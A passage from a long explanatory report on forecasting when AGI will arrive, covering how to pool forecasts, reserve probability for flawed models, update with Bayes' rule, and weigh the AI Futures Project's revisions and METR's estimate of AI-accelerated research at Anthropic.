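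Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026, and they were right. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated the public reaction, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The actual figure was about 0.6%.

However, extending past trends in GDP growth or employment would also have predicted little change, so these results don't show that experts beat trends. They count against inferring rapid change in the whole economy from rising test scores. Inferring AGI from test scores is similar but not identical, because LEAP's AGI only has to be able to do nearly all office and professional work, and employers may take years to start using such a system.

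Accuracy on near-term questions doesn't show whom to believe about distant ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on 38 near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, if one thinks benchmarks leave out most of what AGI requires.

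The tournament will provide a more direct test at the end of 2030. One of its questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Which method to use for which question

| Question | Better guide | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a measured quantity a few years ahead | The recent trend, with a wide range | Energy costs, the 2022 tournament, time horizons |
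| A new benchmark or revenue one year ahead | Several versions of the trend, checked by people who follow the field closely | FrontierMath, the AI Digest survey |
| Whether a known limit will end a trend | Experts on that limit | Budgets for particle accelerators |
| When AI will solve a problem that has no measured trend | Neither method is reliable | Millennium Prize problems |
| GDP or employment a few years ahead | The economy's own trend, on which most forecasters agreed | Outcomes up to late 2026 |
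| AGI by the end of 2036 | Trends for the abilities that tests measure, judgment for the rest | No direct test |

The evidence for trends is strongest in the first row and weakens as the event moves further from anything measured. This fits Fye and colleagues' conclusion that experts are better at predicting whether an event will happen than when it will happen.

An AGI forecaster should therefore rely more on trends than on expert surveys to predict when milestones close to a measured quantity, such as an Automated Coder, will be reached. She can't use trends to estimate how long it will then take to reach AGI, so she has to judge that herself or ask people who work on the missing abilities.

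The experts' 16% is probably too low, but how much to raise it depends on why they chose it. If panelists expect AGI late because they think AI will improve slowly at tasks like METR's, that belief has already made their forecasts for 2026 too low, and their dates for AGI should move much earlier. If they expect it late because AI can't learn a job over several months, the 2026 scores are barely relevant to their reason. Panelists who forecast the time horizon correctly and still gave a late date for AGI would be the most informative people to ask.

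## Combining forecasts and leaving room for what no model contains

The methods give different probabilities of AGI by the end of 2036. A forecaster can combine these into one probability, which is called pooling. She then has to allow for the obstacles and shortcuts that none of the methods includes.

### Two pooling rules

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average their probabilities. The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of their odds. A probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 50% becomes 1. The forecaster multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result, *o*, back into a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*).

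| Forecast of AGI by the end of 2036 | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, counting calendar years | 2.6% | 0.027 |
| Breakthrough model with invented inputs | 67% | 2.03 |
| LEAP's experts | 16% | 0.19 |
| Average of the probabilities | 28% | 0.40 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 18% | 0.22 |

The two pooled figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a recommended forecast. One of the three inputs is invented, and Davidson meant the base rate as a starting point to adjust, not an opinion to average with others. The table leaves out the trend models because they forecast a different event, the arrival of the Automated Coder.

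The rules differ most when a forecast is extreme. If the base rate were 0.26% instead of 2.6%, the average would fall by less than one percentage point, but the geometric mean of odds would halve to 9%.

### When each rule makes sense

Averaging is correct if exactly one of the forecasts comes from a sound model and the forecaster can't tell which. She multiplies each forecast by the probability that its model is the sound one, then adds up the results. If three models are equally plausible, this gives the ordinary average.

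The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging probabilities and shows that the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose that exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, each event should have a pooled probability of one third, and averaging the experts' probabilities gives this result. The geometric mean of odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

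A commenter suggested scaling the results up to add to 100%. The post's author replied that the pooled chance of an event would then depend on which other questions the experts had answered. A timeline forecaster can partly avoid the problem by pooling the chance of AGI by the end of each year, which always produces a valid curve. But the curve would give a different chance for 2032–2036 than pooling the experts' figures for that period directly.

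The main argument for the geometric mean of odds is that forecasters who give more extreme probabilities tend to be better informed. Another commenter simulated well-calibrated experts who watch the same evidence build up but stop at different times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities. The geometric mean of odds gives their forecasts more influence, and it did better than averaging in the simulation.

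Averaging can also give one careless person too much influence. If nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth person says 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying. But sometimes the tenth person is the only one who looked up the answer, and we can't tell from the numbers alone which case it is.

On 847 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had settled, combining forecasts by the geometric mean of odds gave an average squared error of 0.130, compared with 0.138 for averaging. Giving recent forecasts more weight lowered the errors to 0.116 and 0.122 respectively, so the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of rule. These results are a limited guide to pooling forecasts of AGI, because the questions had been settled and people had been able to update their forecasts as news came in.

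Sometimes neither rule is right. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and both end at 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by three to one. Multiplying these ratios gives nine to one, so the combined probability is 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined probability would be 50%. Forecasters of AGI mostly look at the same evidence, so multiplying their ratios would usually count it several times.

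Some forecasters also "extremise" the pooled forecast by raising its odds to a power above 1, to correct for a group that is too cautious. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 made almost no difference under one scoring rule and made the forecasts worse under another. We have no record of settled AGI forecasts to use in choosing a power, so it is safer to leave this step out.

### Epoch AI's pools of models and judgments

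In a 2023 review, Epoch AI used both rules. It averaged the probabilities from five models because each model starts from different assumptions. For five judgment-based forecasts, it took the geometric mean of odds because each forecaster had already considered everything they knew. These came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, Metaculus, Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Epoch AI's staff set the weights.

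| Pool | AI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Five judgments | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

The medians are 44 years apart mainly because the inputs differ, not because of the two rules. Averaging the judgments for 2050 also gives 57%, and the geometric mean of odds for the models gives about 24%. Among the inputs, Cotra's biological anchors gave a 47% chance by 2050, while Davidson's base rates gave 11%.

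The pooled forecast depended heavily on the weights. One staff member gave Cotra's model 83% of the weight, which implies a pooled chance of about 41% by 2050. Another gave it 14%, which implies a chance of about 16%.

The review is now mainly of historical interest, since its forecasts predate current AI models and used several definitions of advanced AI, but its explanation of the forecasting models' late median is still useful. Outside-view models give a lot of probability to dates centuries away, and Epoch AI thought these dates most likely represented futures in which AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. Models that extrapolate known inputs exclude those futures. An average of both kinds therefore already includes some probability for unknown inventions, although nobody chose the amount deliberately.

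### A share for flawed models

A forecaster can choose that amount deliberately by asking how likely her models are to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this approach for catastrophic risks, such as the fear that a particle collider might endanger humanity. They pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

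P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening when the argument is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

In the AGI example, the forecaster might give a 15% chance that the whole pool is misguided, and use the base rate of 2.6% in that case. Her forecast becomes 0.85 × 28.5% + 0.15 × 2.6%, or about 25%. The table shows how the forecast changes with the size of the reserve (15% here) and with the fallback, which is the chance of AGI if the pool is misguided.

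| Reserve | Fallback of 2.6% | Fallback of 10% | Fallback of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | 26% | 33% |
| 30% | 21% | 23% | 38% |
| 50% | 16% | 19% | 44% |

The fallback matters at least as much as the reserve, and Ord and colleagues admit that it is usually even harder to estimate. The base rate is a questionable fallback here because it already makes up a third of the pool. The 15% reserve raises its total weight to 43%, so a reserve meant to allow for the models being wrong also increases reliance on one of them.

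Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the reserve by considering separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it adequately, and whether the calculations are correct. For a timeline, the theory might be that more effective compute keeps producing more general ability, and the model might be a particular growth curve. If a forecaster gives these conditions probabilities of 90%, 80% and 95%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has a 68% chance of being sound, so her reserve should be 32%, about twice the 15% she started with.

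An error counts only if it is large enough to matter for the forecast. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use, but many such errors would move an AGI date by a few weeks at most. The spreadsheet error in Armstrong and Sotala's study was serious because it produced the main finding about experts.

The formula changes extreme forecasts the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI a 0.4% chance by 2043. If their framework has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and the event has a 20% chance in that case, the overall chance is about 2.4%, roughly six times as high. The same reasoning lowers a forecast of 99%.

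### An entry for unnamed gaps

Another method is to add the unknown obstacles to the model as a separate delay. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) does this in one of the models behind AI 2027. It forecasts when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and cheaper.

Their benchmarks-and-gaps model first estimates when AI will roughly match the best human on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems. It then adds the time needed to close each gap between that test and real work. The table gives the median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 rate, from Lifland, Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch.

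| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The last row, the allowance for unknown unknowns, makes up about 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. These shares are approximate because the medians of skewed estimates don't add up exactly.

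An explicit entry lets readers see the allowance and replace it with their own. But Lifland and Jurkovic gave no reasons for their numbers, and the reasons printed for FutureSearch's repeat those it gave for working without feedback. Each entry is also a range of positive delays (Lifland's 80% range is one to 30 months), so it can only make the forecast later and can't represent a shortcut.

A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected to the method itself, because people are bad at judging which abilities a task requires and keep finding new gaps after AI closes the original ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding or AGI, with the concession that people once thought chess required AGI. If the critic is right, unnamed gaps should probably get a larger allowance than any named gap, but Lifland gives them less than a third of what he gives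 the largest named gap.

### Errors in the model itself

An allowance for missing skills doesn't cover mistakes in a model's equations. A computational physicist examined the code of the AI 2027 timelines model and found several problems with its structure. In the simpler version, which extends METR's time horizons, Lifland and Jurkovic gave 40% to 45% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, regardless of the starting horizon.

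Another reader tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second. With steady doubling, making up the difference would take more than 13 years, but the model's median moved only eight years, from 2027 to 2035, and its most likely date hardly changed.

The physicist also drew six curves that arguably fit METR's few data points, depending on which points one ignores. On those curves, the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The physicist found that the simulation in the benchmarks-and-gaps model used the forecasters' own dates for RE-Bench instead of the curve they had fitted to the scores.

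The developers acknowledged several mistakes and paid the critic $500. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and argued that forecasting AGI requires guessing some important quantities that there is no data on. That is a fair defence of publishing the model, but the criticism showed that its dates depended much more on the developers' judgment than the charts suggested. The model was therefore weak evidence for anyone who didn't already trust that judgment.

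Lifland had meanwhile revised his benchmarks-and-gaps model in response to criticism from another reader, Peter Johnson. The changes moved its median from December 2028 to March 2030. This one round of corrections shifted the median by 15 months, nearly three times his allowance for unnamed gaps.

Lifland and Jurkovic also adjusted their forecasts for factors outside the model, such as geopolitics. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that this is necessary because forecasting within a model makes it hard to consider every factor. Lifland's overall median was 2030, compared with 2028 in the original benchmarks-and-gaps model. In August 2026, Lifland wrote that he was glad he had pushed his forecast later, because 2030 now looked more accurate to him. This is only mild support for the adjustment, since the milestone still hasn't arrived.

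### Ranges based on past errors

If a method has a track record, a forecaster can use its past errors to set the width of her range. Lee and Scholtes (2014), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, describe the standard procedure. She hindcasts, as Farmer and Lafond did with technology costs, and records how far each forecast missed. For an 80% range, she finds the limits that contain the middle 80% of those errors and applies them to her new forecast.

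Kaack, Apt and colleagues found in *The Applicability of Empirical Prediction Intervals to Energy Forecasting* that such ranges can be fairly well calibrated for energy forecasts. The most serious problems, both of which are worse for AGI, were that the nature of the errors changed over time and that there were few past forecasts to learn from.

A forecaster can make a rough correction even if she knows only how often earlier ranges were right. Suppose her median for AGI is ten years from now and her 80% range runs from five to 20 years, a factor of two either way. In the past, similar 80% ranges contained only half of the outcomes. For a normal distribution, the middle 80% extends 1.28 standard deviations each way and the middle 50% extends 0.67, so her ranges were too narrow by a factor of 1.9. Widening her current range by that factor on a logarithmic scale makes it a factor of 2^1.9,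 or 3.7, either way, which is about 2.7 to 37 years.

Widening the range makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. The median stays at ten years, but the chance of AGI within five years rises from 10% to 25%.

If past errors also show that a method is biased, the forecaster should move the median too. For AGI, the direction depends on which past errors she uses. Errors in recent forecasts of AI benchmarks would move it earlier, because progress was mostly faster than people expected, while errors in the technology forecasts of the 1960s would move it later.

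Planners of large construction projects make a similar correction using a method associated with Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies cost and schedule overruns. They collect finished projects of the same kind, compare actual costs or durations with the original estimates, and raise the new estimate accordingly. If comparable projects typically took 1.5 times as long as planned, an 8-year plan becomes a 12-year forecast.

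This method works for projects like building a data centre, which people have done many times. Nobody has finished an AGI project, and the closest comparisons are research programmes, many of which never reached their goal and so have no final duration. The method also requires an original plan. It can correct a company's own schedule for AGI, but applying it to LEAP's experts would add delays to their forecasts that they may already have included.

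### Shortcuts as well as obstacles

Allowing for unknown unknowns can move a forecast earlier or later, though people often assume it means choosing a later date. Ord and colleagues considered a version of this problem and agreed that extra uncertainty could lower the probability of an event as easily as raise it, unless the original estimate is so extreme that almost any alternative lies on one side of it. A forecast of 28% is not extreme, so a flaw in the pool could move it either way.

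Suppose there is a 10% chance of an unknown obstacle that would prevent AGI before the end of 2036, and an independent 10% chance of an unknown shortcut that would produce it by then. If both occur, assume that the shortcut gets around the obstacle. The obstacle alone lowers the pooled forecast from 28.5% to 25.7%. The shortcut then produces AGI in a tenth of the remaining 74.3%, which raises the total to 33%. Equal chances of an obstacle and a shortcut raise the forecast here because most futures in the pool don't have AGI by the end of 2036, so a shortcut can change more of them than an obstacle can.

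Obstacles and shortcuts may not be equally likely, but past forecasts have erred in both directions. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of each, even if she ends up giving more weight to obstacles.

Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project adjusted his simulations of the time between an Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI to account for factors the model leaves out. In a quarter of the simulations, he set a minimum of six months to allow for unknown steps that must happen in sequence. He also set a maximum of two, five or ten years in three-quarters of the simulations, because the model omits the possibility that AI will speed up hardware research.

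The project had recently found an obstacle of this kind. Until its August update, the model hadn't included the time needed to retrain AI systems after finding better algorithms. The group warned that there might be similar omissions it hadn't thought of.

### How much judgment remains

Even forecasters who share a model can disagree about how much to add for what it leaves out. In the August 2026 forecasts from Lifland and colleagues, the median dates for the Automated Coder were a little over two years apart, but the 90th percentiles were 40 years apart.

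| Forecaster | 90% chance of an Automated Coder by | Adjustment to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2030 | One month earlier and slightly more confident, because several methods agreed |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2050 | Lower probabilities, because the model seemed too confident |
| Eli Lifland | October 2070 | Later, mainly for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data |

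Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He cut these to 60% and 80%. In Ord and colleagues' formula, this is like assigning an 11% to 14% probability to the model being wrong and no Automated Coder arriving by those dates.

The three also chose different inputs for the model, so the 40-year gap doesn't come only from differences in their reserves. But it does show that people who share a method and most of the evidence can still disagree widely, especially about late dates. Sarma and colleagues report that, more generally, people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different timelines.

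Averaging the three forecasts wouldn't remove the errors they share. If the model omits an important obstacle that none of the forecasters has noticed, all three forecasts omit it too.

### Whether a reserve is arbitrary

Critics can reasonably object that no data determines whether to reserve 5%, 15% or 50%. A forecaster can get nearly any answer she likes by choosing the reserve and the fallback, and the formula makes her preference look like a calculation. In the earlier table, the same pooled forecast of 28% led to final answers between 16% and 44%.

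The best reply is that leaving out the reserve sets the chance of a serious flaw at zero, which is much harder to defend than 15%, given how often people have found serious flaws in timeline models. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about catastrophic risks, where even crude estimates of the chance of error are enough to change the conclusion.

This justifies having a reserve but not any particular size. A forecaster can limit her discretion by choosing the reserve and the fallback before she calculates the pool, and by basing them on a track record where one exists, such as how often similar ranges contained the outcome. She should also publish the forecast with and without the reserve, here 25% and 28%, so that readers can substitute their own numbers.

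## Revising the forecast when evidence arrives

A forecast made at the end of 2026 will soon need changing. A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to decide how much to change it. She writes her belief in two competing hypotheses as the odds of the first against the second, then multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the new evidence is under the first hypothesis as under the second.

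### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs either no further breakthroughs or several. She is waiting to see whether an AI built with existing methods will keep improving for six months in an office job. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | No further breakthrough needed | Several needed |
|---|---|---|
| Her probability today | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | 80% | 20% |
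| Chance of seeing the result during 2027 | 60% | 15% |
| Her probability if the result appears | 50% | 50% |
| Her probability if it does not | 11% | 89% |

Today she thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI needs no breakthrough. She gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 if none is needed and a 20% chance if one is, so her overall forecast is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%, or 32%. The result is four times as likely if no breakthrough is needed, so seeing it raises her probability that none is needed from 20% to 50%. Her forecast for AGI by the end of 2036 then rises to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%, or 50%.

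If the result doesn't appear, the likelihood ratio is 40% to 85%, and her forecast falls to 26%. She thinks the result has a 24% chance of appearing, so the weighted average of her two possible forecasts is 0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 26% ≈ 32%, which is her current forecast. Today's forecast should always equal the average of the forecasts she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If she is sure that next year's evidence will make her expect AGI sooner, she should already expect it sooner.

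### When nothing happens

A year without AGI is also evidence. If the hazard is constant under each hypothesis, AGI has about a 15% chance of arriving in any given year if no further breakthrough is needed, and about a 2% chance if several are. One year without AGI lowers the probability that no further breakthrough is needed from 20% to 18%, and the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 from 32% to 29%. The second drop is mostly because one less year remains before the end of 2036. After five years without AGI, the two probabilities are 11% and 16%.

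A year of ordinary progress can move the near and distant parts of a forecast in different directions. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability of fully automated AI research before 2028 because he had thought unusually fast progress was plausible that year and it didn't happen. He saw a reasonable case for raising his probability by 2033, since the year had made the time-horizon trend look more dependable, but he didn't think this outweighed the evidence for lowering it.

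### When a listed obstacle falls

In the earlier model with one breakthrough every five years on average, AGI had a 67% chance of arriving within ten years. If one of the necessary breakthroughs arrived tomorrow, every list of missing breakthroughs would be one item shorter, and the chance would rise to 82%. If a forecaster thought there was only a 50% chance that the new system had the ability on her list, rather than something else with the same name, her forecast would rise to about 75%.

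If overcoming the obstacle took a new idea, the forecaster only needs to remove it from her list. If existing methods were enough, as they seem to have been for some of the agents that mastered ARC-AGI-3, other items on the list may not need new ideas either, so she should also give more weight to "no further breakthrough needed".

### When an unlisted invention appears

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend has no reason to change her forecast when a new method leaves the trend on its old line, however impressive the method is. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes a faster trend to reasoning models. It fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability, tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it, and found that three of the four measures had sped up. A forecaster still using the older, slower line should have moved her dates earlier.

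An unlisted shortcut also shows that such shortcuts appear more often than the forecaster may have thought. Suppose she had estimated a 10% chance of one within ten years, or roughly one in 90 years, and one appears in the first year. She can count her earlier estimate as one virtual success, as Davidson did, which makes two shortcuts in 91 years. The chance of another in the remaining nine years is then about 17%, compared with 9% if none had appeared.

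### Five forecasts from one group

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in public more often than most forecasters. The table gives two members' medians.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 model | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
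| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The scenario in Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) was faster than the team's medians. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the story in 2027 because he still considered that the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Readers often took 2027 as the group's forecast, and in November 2025 the team added a note to *AI 2027* to correct this misreading.

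The December dates came from a new model based on time horizons. Lifland's date moved about two years later even though his milestone had become easier, changing from a superhuman coder to the somewhat less capable Automated Coder. His forecast for the same milestone must therefore have moved by more than two years.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier again, after switching to version 1.1 of METR's test and adding results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo had also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, too. They gave some weight to the revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, which had passed $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release, and a little to researchers at AI companies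 who kept predicting even earlier dates.

The August revision was small. It rested mainly on the new methods that extrapolate coding uplift and revenue.

In November the group changed the milestone. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by about a year or more, since Lifland and colleagues report that in August he gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Comparing his forecast of an Automated Coder in November 2027 with his forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would wrongly suggest that he had hardly moved. The group now gives a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. It names METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest reason.

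### METR's estimate and its limits

METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table compares the recent pace of improvement with the earlier one.

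| Estimate | Recent pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers | 1.4x |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

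METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports, however, that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own research.

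Lifland and colleagues read METR's figures as a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. If the overall pace doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7x. The same calculation gives 1.2x for an overall speed-up of 1.3x, 2.4x for one of 3x, and 1.3x for the 1.4x figure that includes all developers.

A speed-up of that size would mean that AI helps researchers much more than 1.7-fold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers the case where AI doubles overall progress. Ability depends on training computation as well as algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Under the Cobb–Douglas model, with labour and experiments equally important, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster,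 so she estimates roughly 10x, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff gave figures as high as 12x in informal polls, but METR gave these little weight because people had answered without much thought.

### What to do with a very surprising observation

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. When a forecaster sees something that was this unlikely under her model, either the observation is misleading or the model is wrong, and she should raise her probability of each.

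Suppose she trusts the model completely. She thinks METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio of 8 raises her probability from 4% to only 25%, so she should still think the true speed-up is probably smaller.

But she shouldn't trust the model completely. Suppose that, before the report, she thought there was a 15% chance that the model was seriously wrong, and that if it was, the chance of such a speed-up was 50% rather than the model's 4%. If the chances of a true or a false report are the same as before, METR would report the speed-up 45% of the time if the model is wrong and about 13% of the time if it is right. The report therefore raises the chance that the model is wrong from 15% to 38%.

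Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model, though they called the analysis highly preliminary. They also kept the model unchanged and selected the simulations that matched METR's figure of a 1.7x speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. This is a weak basis for a date because under 4% of the simulations in Kokotajlo's version had a speed-up that large, and if the model leaves out something important, those simulations may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the predicted date moved later.

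The estimate also calls for caution because it changed so abruptly. In August, Lifland and colleagues compared reality with AI 2027 and found that AI's contribution to research speed was far behind the other measures. Three months later, they estimated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. AI did improve in those months, but much of such a large shift probably came from the change in how they estimated it.

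### Criticism of the November revision

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the group had moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and points out that small errors in an estimated rate of acceleration produce large errors in the predicted date.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) also thought the news should have surprised people less, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. A forecaster who took that estimate seriously would have partly revised their forecast in September. Outsiders had a reason to discount a company's statement about its own product, so METR's agreement was real news. But that reason still partly applies, because Anthropic supplied the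 data and decided what METR could publish.

Another critic redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that it also fits one large jump when Anthropic's Mythos models appeared, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. If AI caused 80% of that increase in pace, it made progress about 1.5 times as fast. A jump from one unusually large model wouldn't repeat every year, so any extrapolation depends on whether there was a jump, and the graph has too few points to show whether there was one.

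Forecasters who accept METR's estimate still have to decide what it is evidence for. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards an earlier date for automated AI research, but only moderately towards the view that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, because a shortage of computation for experiments could still slow it down later. He adds that people who doubt that AI sped up progress can't ignore the report either. If progress really is faster, something else must have caused it, such as AI being easier to improve than they had thought.

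The report is weaker evidence about AGI by the end of 2036 than about automated coding, because it concerns well-specified tasks. In the example with two hypotheses, a forecaster might judge the report twice as likely if no further breakthrough is needed as if one is. That would raise her probability that no further breakthrough is needed from 20% to 33%, and her forecast of AGI by the end of 2036 from 32% to 40%.

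### One signal counted several times

The November post reaches its dates by several methods, which look like independent support.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Self-reports |
| Extending the share of research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 | Anthropic's graph |
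| Simulations that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 | METR's estimate |

Most of this evidence comes from inside Anthropic over about a year, so an error in how the company measures its models, or an unusually good year there, would affect several rows together. The April revision had a similar weakness because Opus 4.6, one of the newly added models, both helped shorten the estimated doubling time and led Kokotajlo to lower the required horizon.

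It is easy to misapply Bayes' rule by treating related results as independent. In the worked example, a second, independent result that is four times as likely under "no further breakthrough needed" would raise the probability of that hypothesis from 50% to 80%. But if the second result is the same model's score on a similar test, the forecaster would have expected it under either hypothesis after seeing the first. Its likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so she should stay near 50%.

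### Whether the forecast allows for a slowdown

Before August, the AI Futures Project's supporting documents implied that its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. In August, the project settled on assuming no deliberate slowdown. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the change in the forecast between April and August came from fixing this inconsistency.

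A forecast's assumption about whether AI development will be deliberately slowed matters more as the forecast dates get closer and people become more alarmed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its improvement of AI. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by the end of 2036 without a deliberate slowdown and 20% with one, and gives a slowdown a 25% chance. Her overall forecast is 35%. She should publish all of these numbers, because a law that slows AI down would change her overall forecast without showing that she had misjudged the technology.

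### Signs to watch

A forecaster who decides in advance what would change her mind is less likely to explain away evidence against her forecast later. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* did this by naming, in its full title, an observation that would "radically shorten" its author's timelines. The table lists some possible signs for AGI by the end of 2036.

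| Observation | Effect on the forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods close a listed gap, such as learning a job over several months | Earlier | Other gaps may not need new ideas either |
| A new method lifts several measures above trend, and they keep growing faster for a year | Earlier | The old trend underestimated how much inventions would help |
| AI repeatedly invents training methods as good as researchers' own | Earlier | The supply of breakthroughs no longer depends only on people |
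| Other developers' progress doubles too | Earlier | The speed-up is not peculiar to Anthropic or its index |
| A new method arrives and the trend stays on its line | None | The trend already assumed such inventions |
| A listed gap persists despite a hundredfold increase in computation | Later | The gap probably needs a new idea |
| Progress slows while spending and computation keep growing | Later | Useful inventions are arriving less often |
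| Test scores keep rising but research projects take as long as before | Later | The tests leave out the work that limits research |

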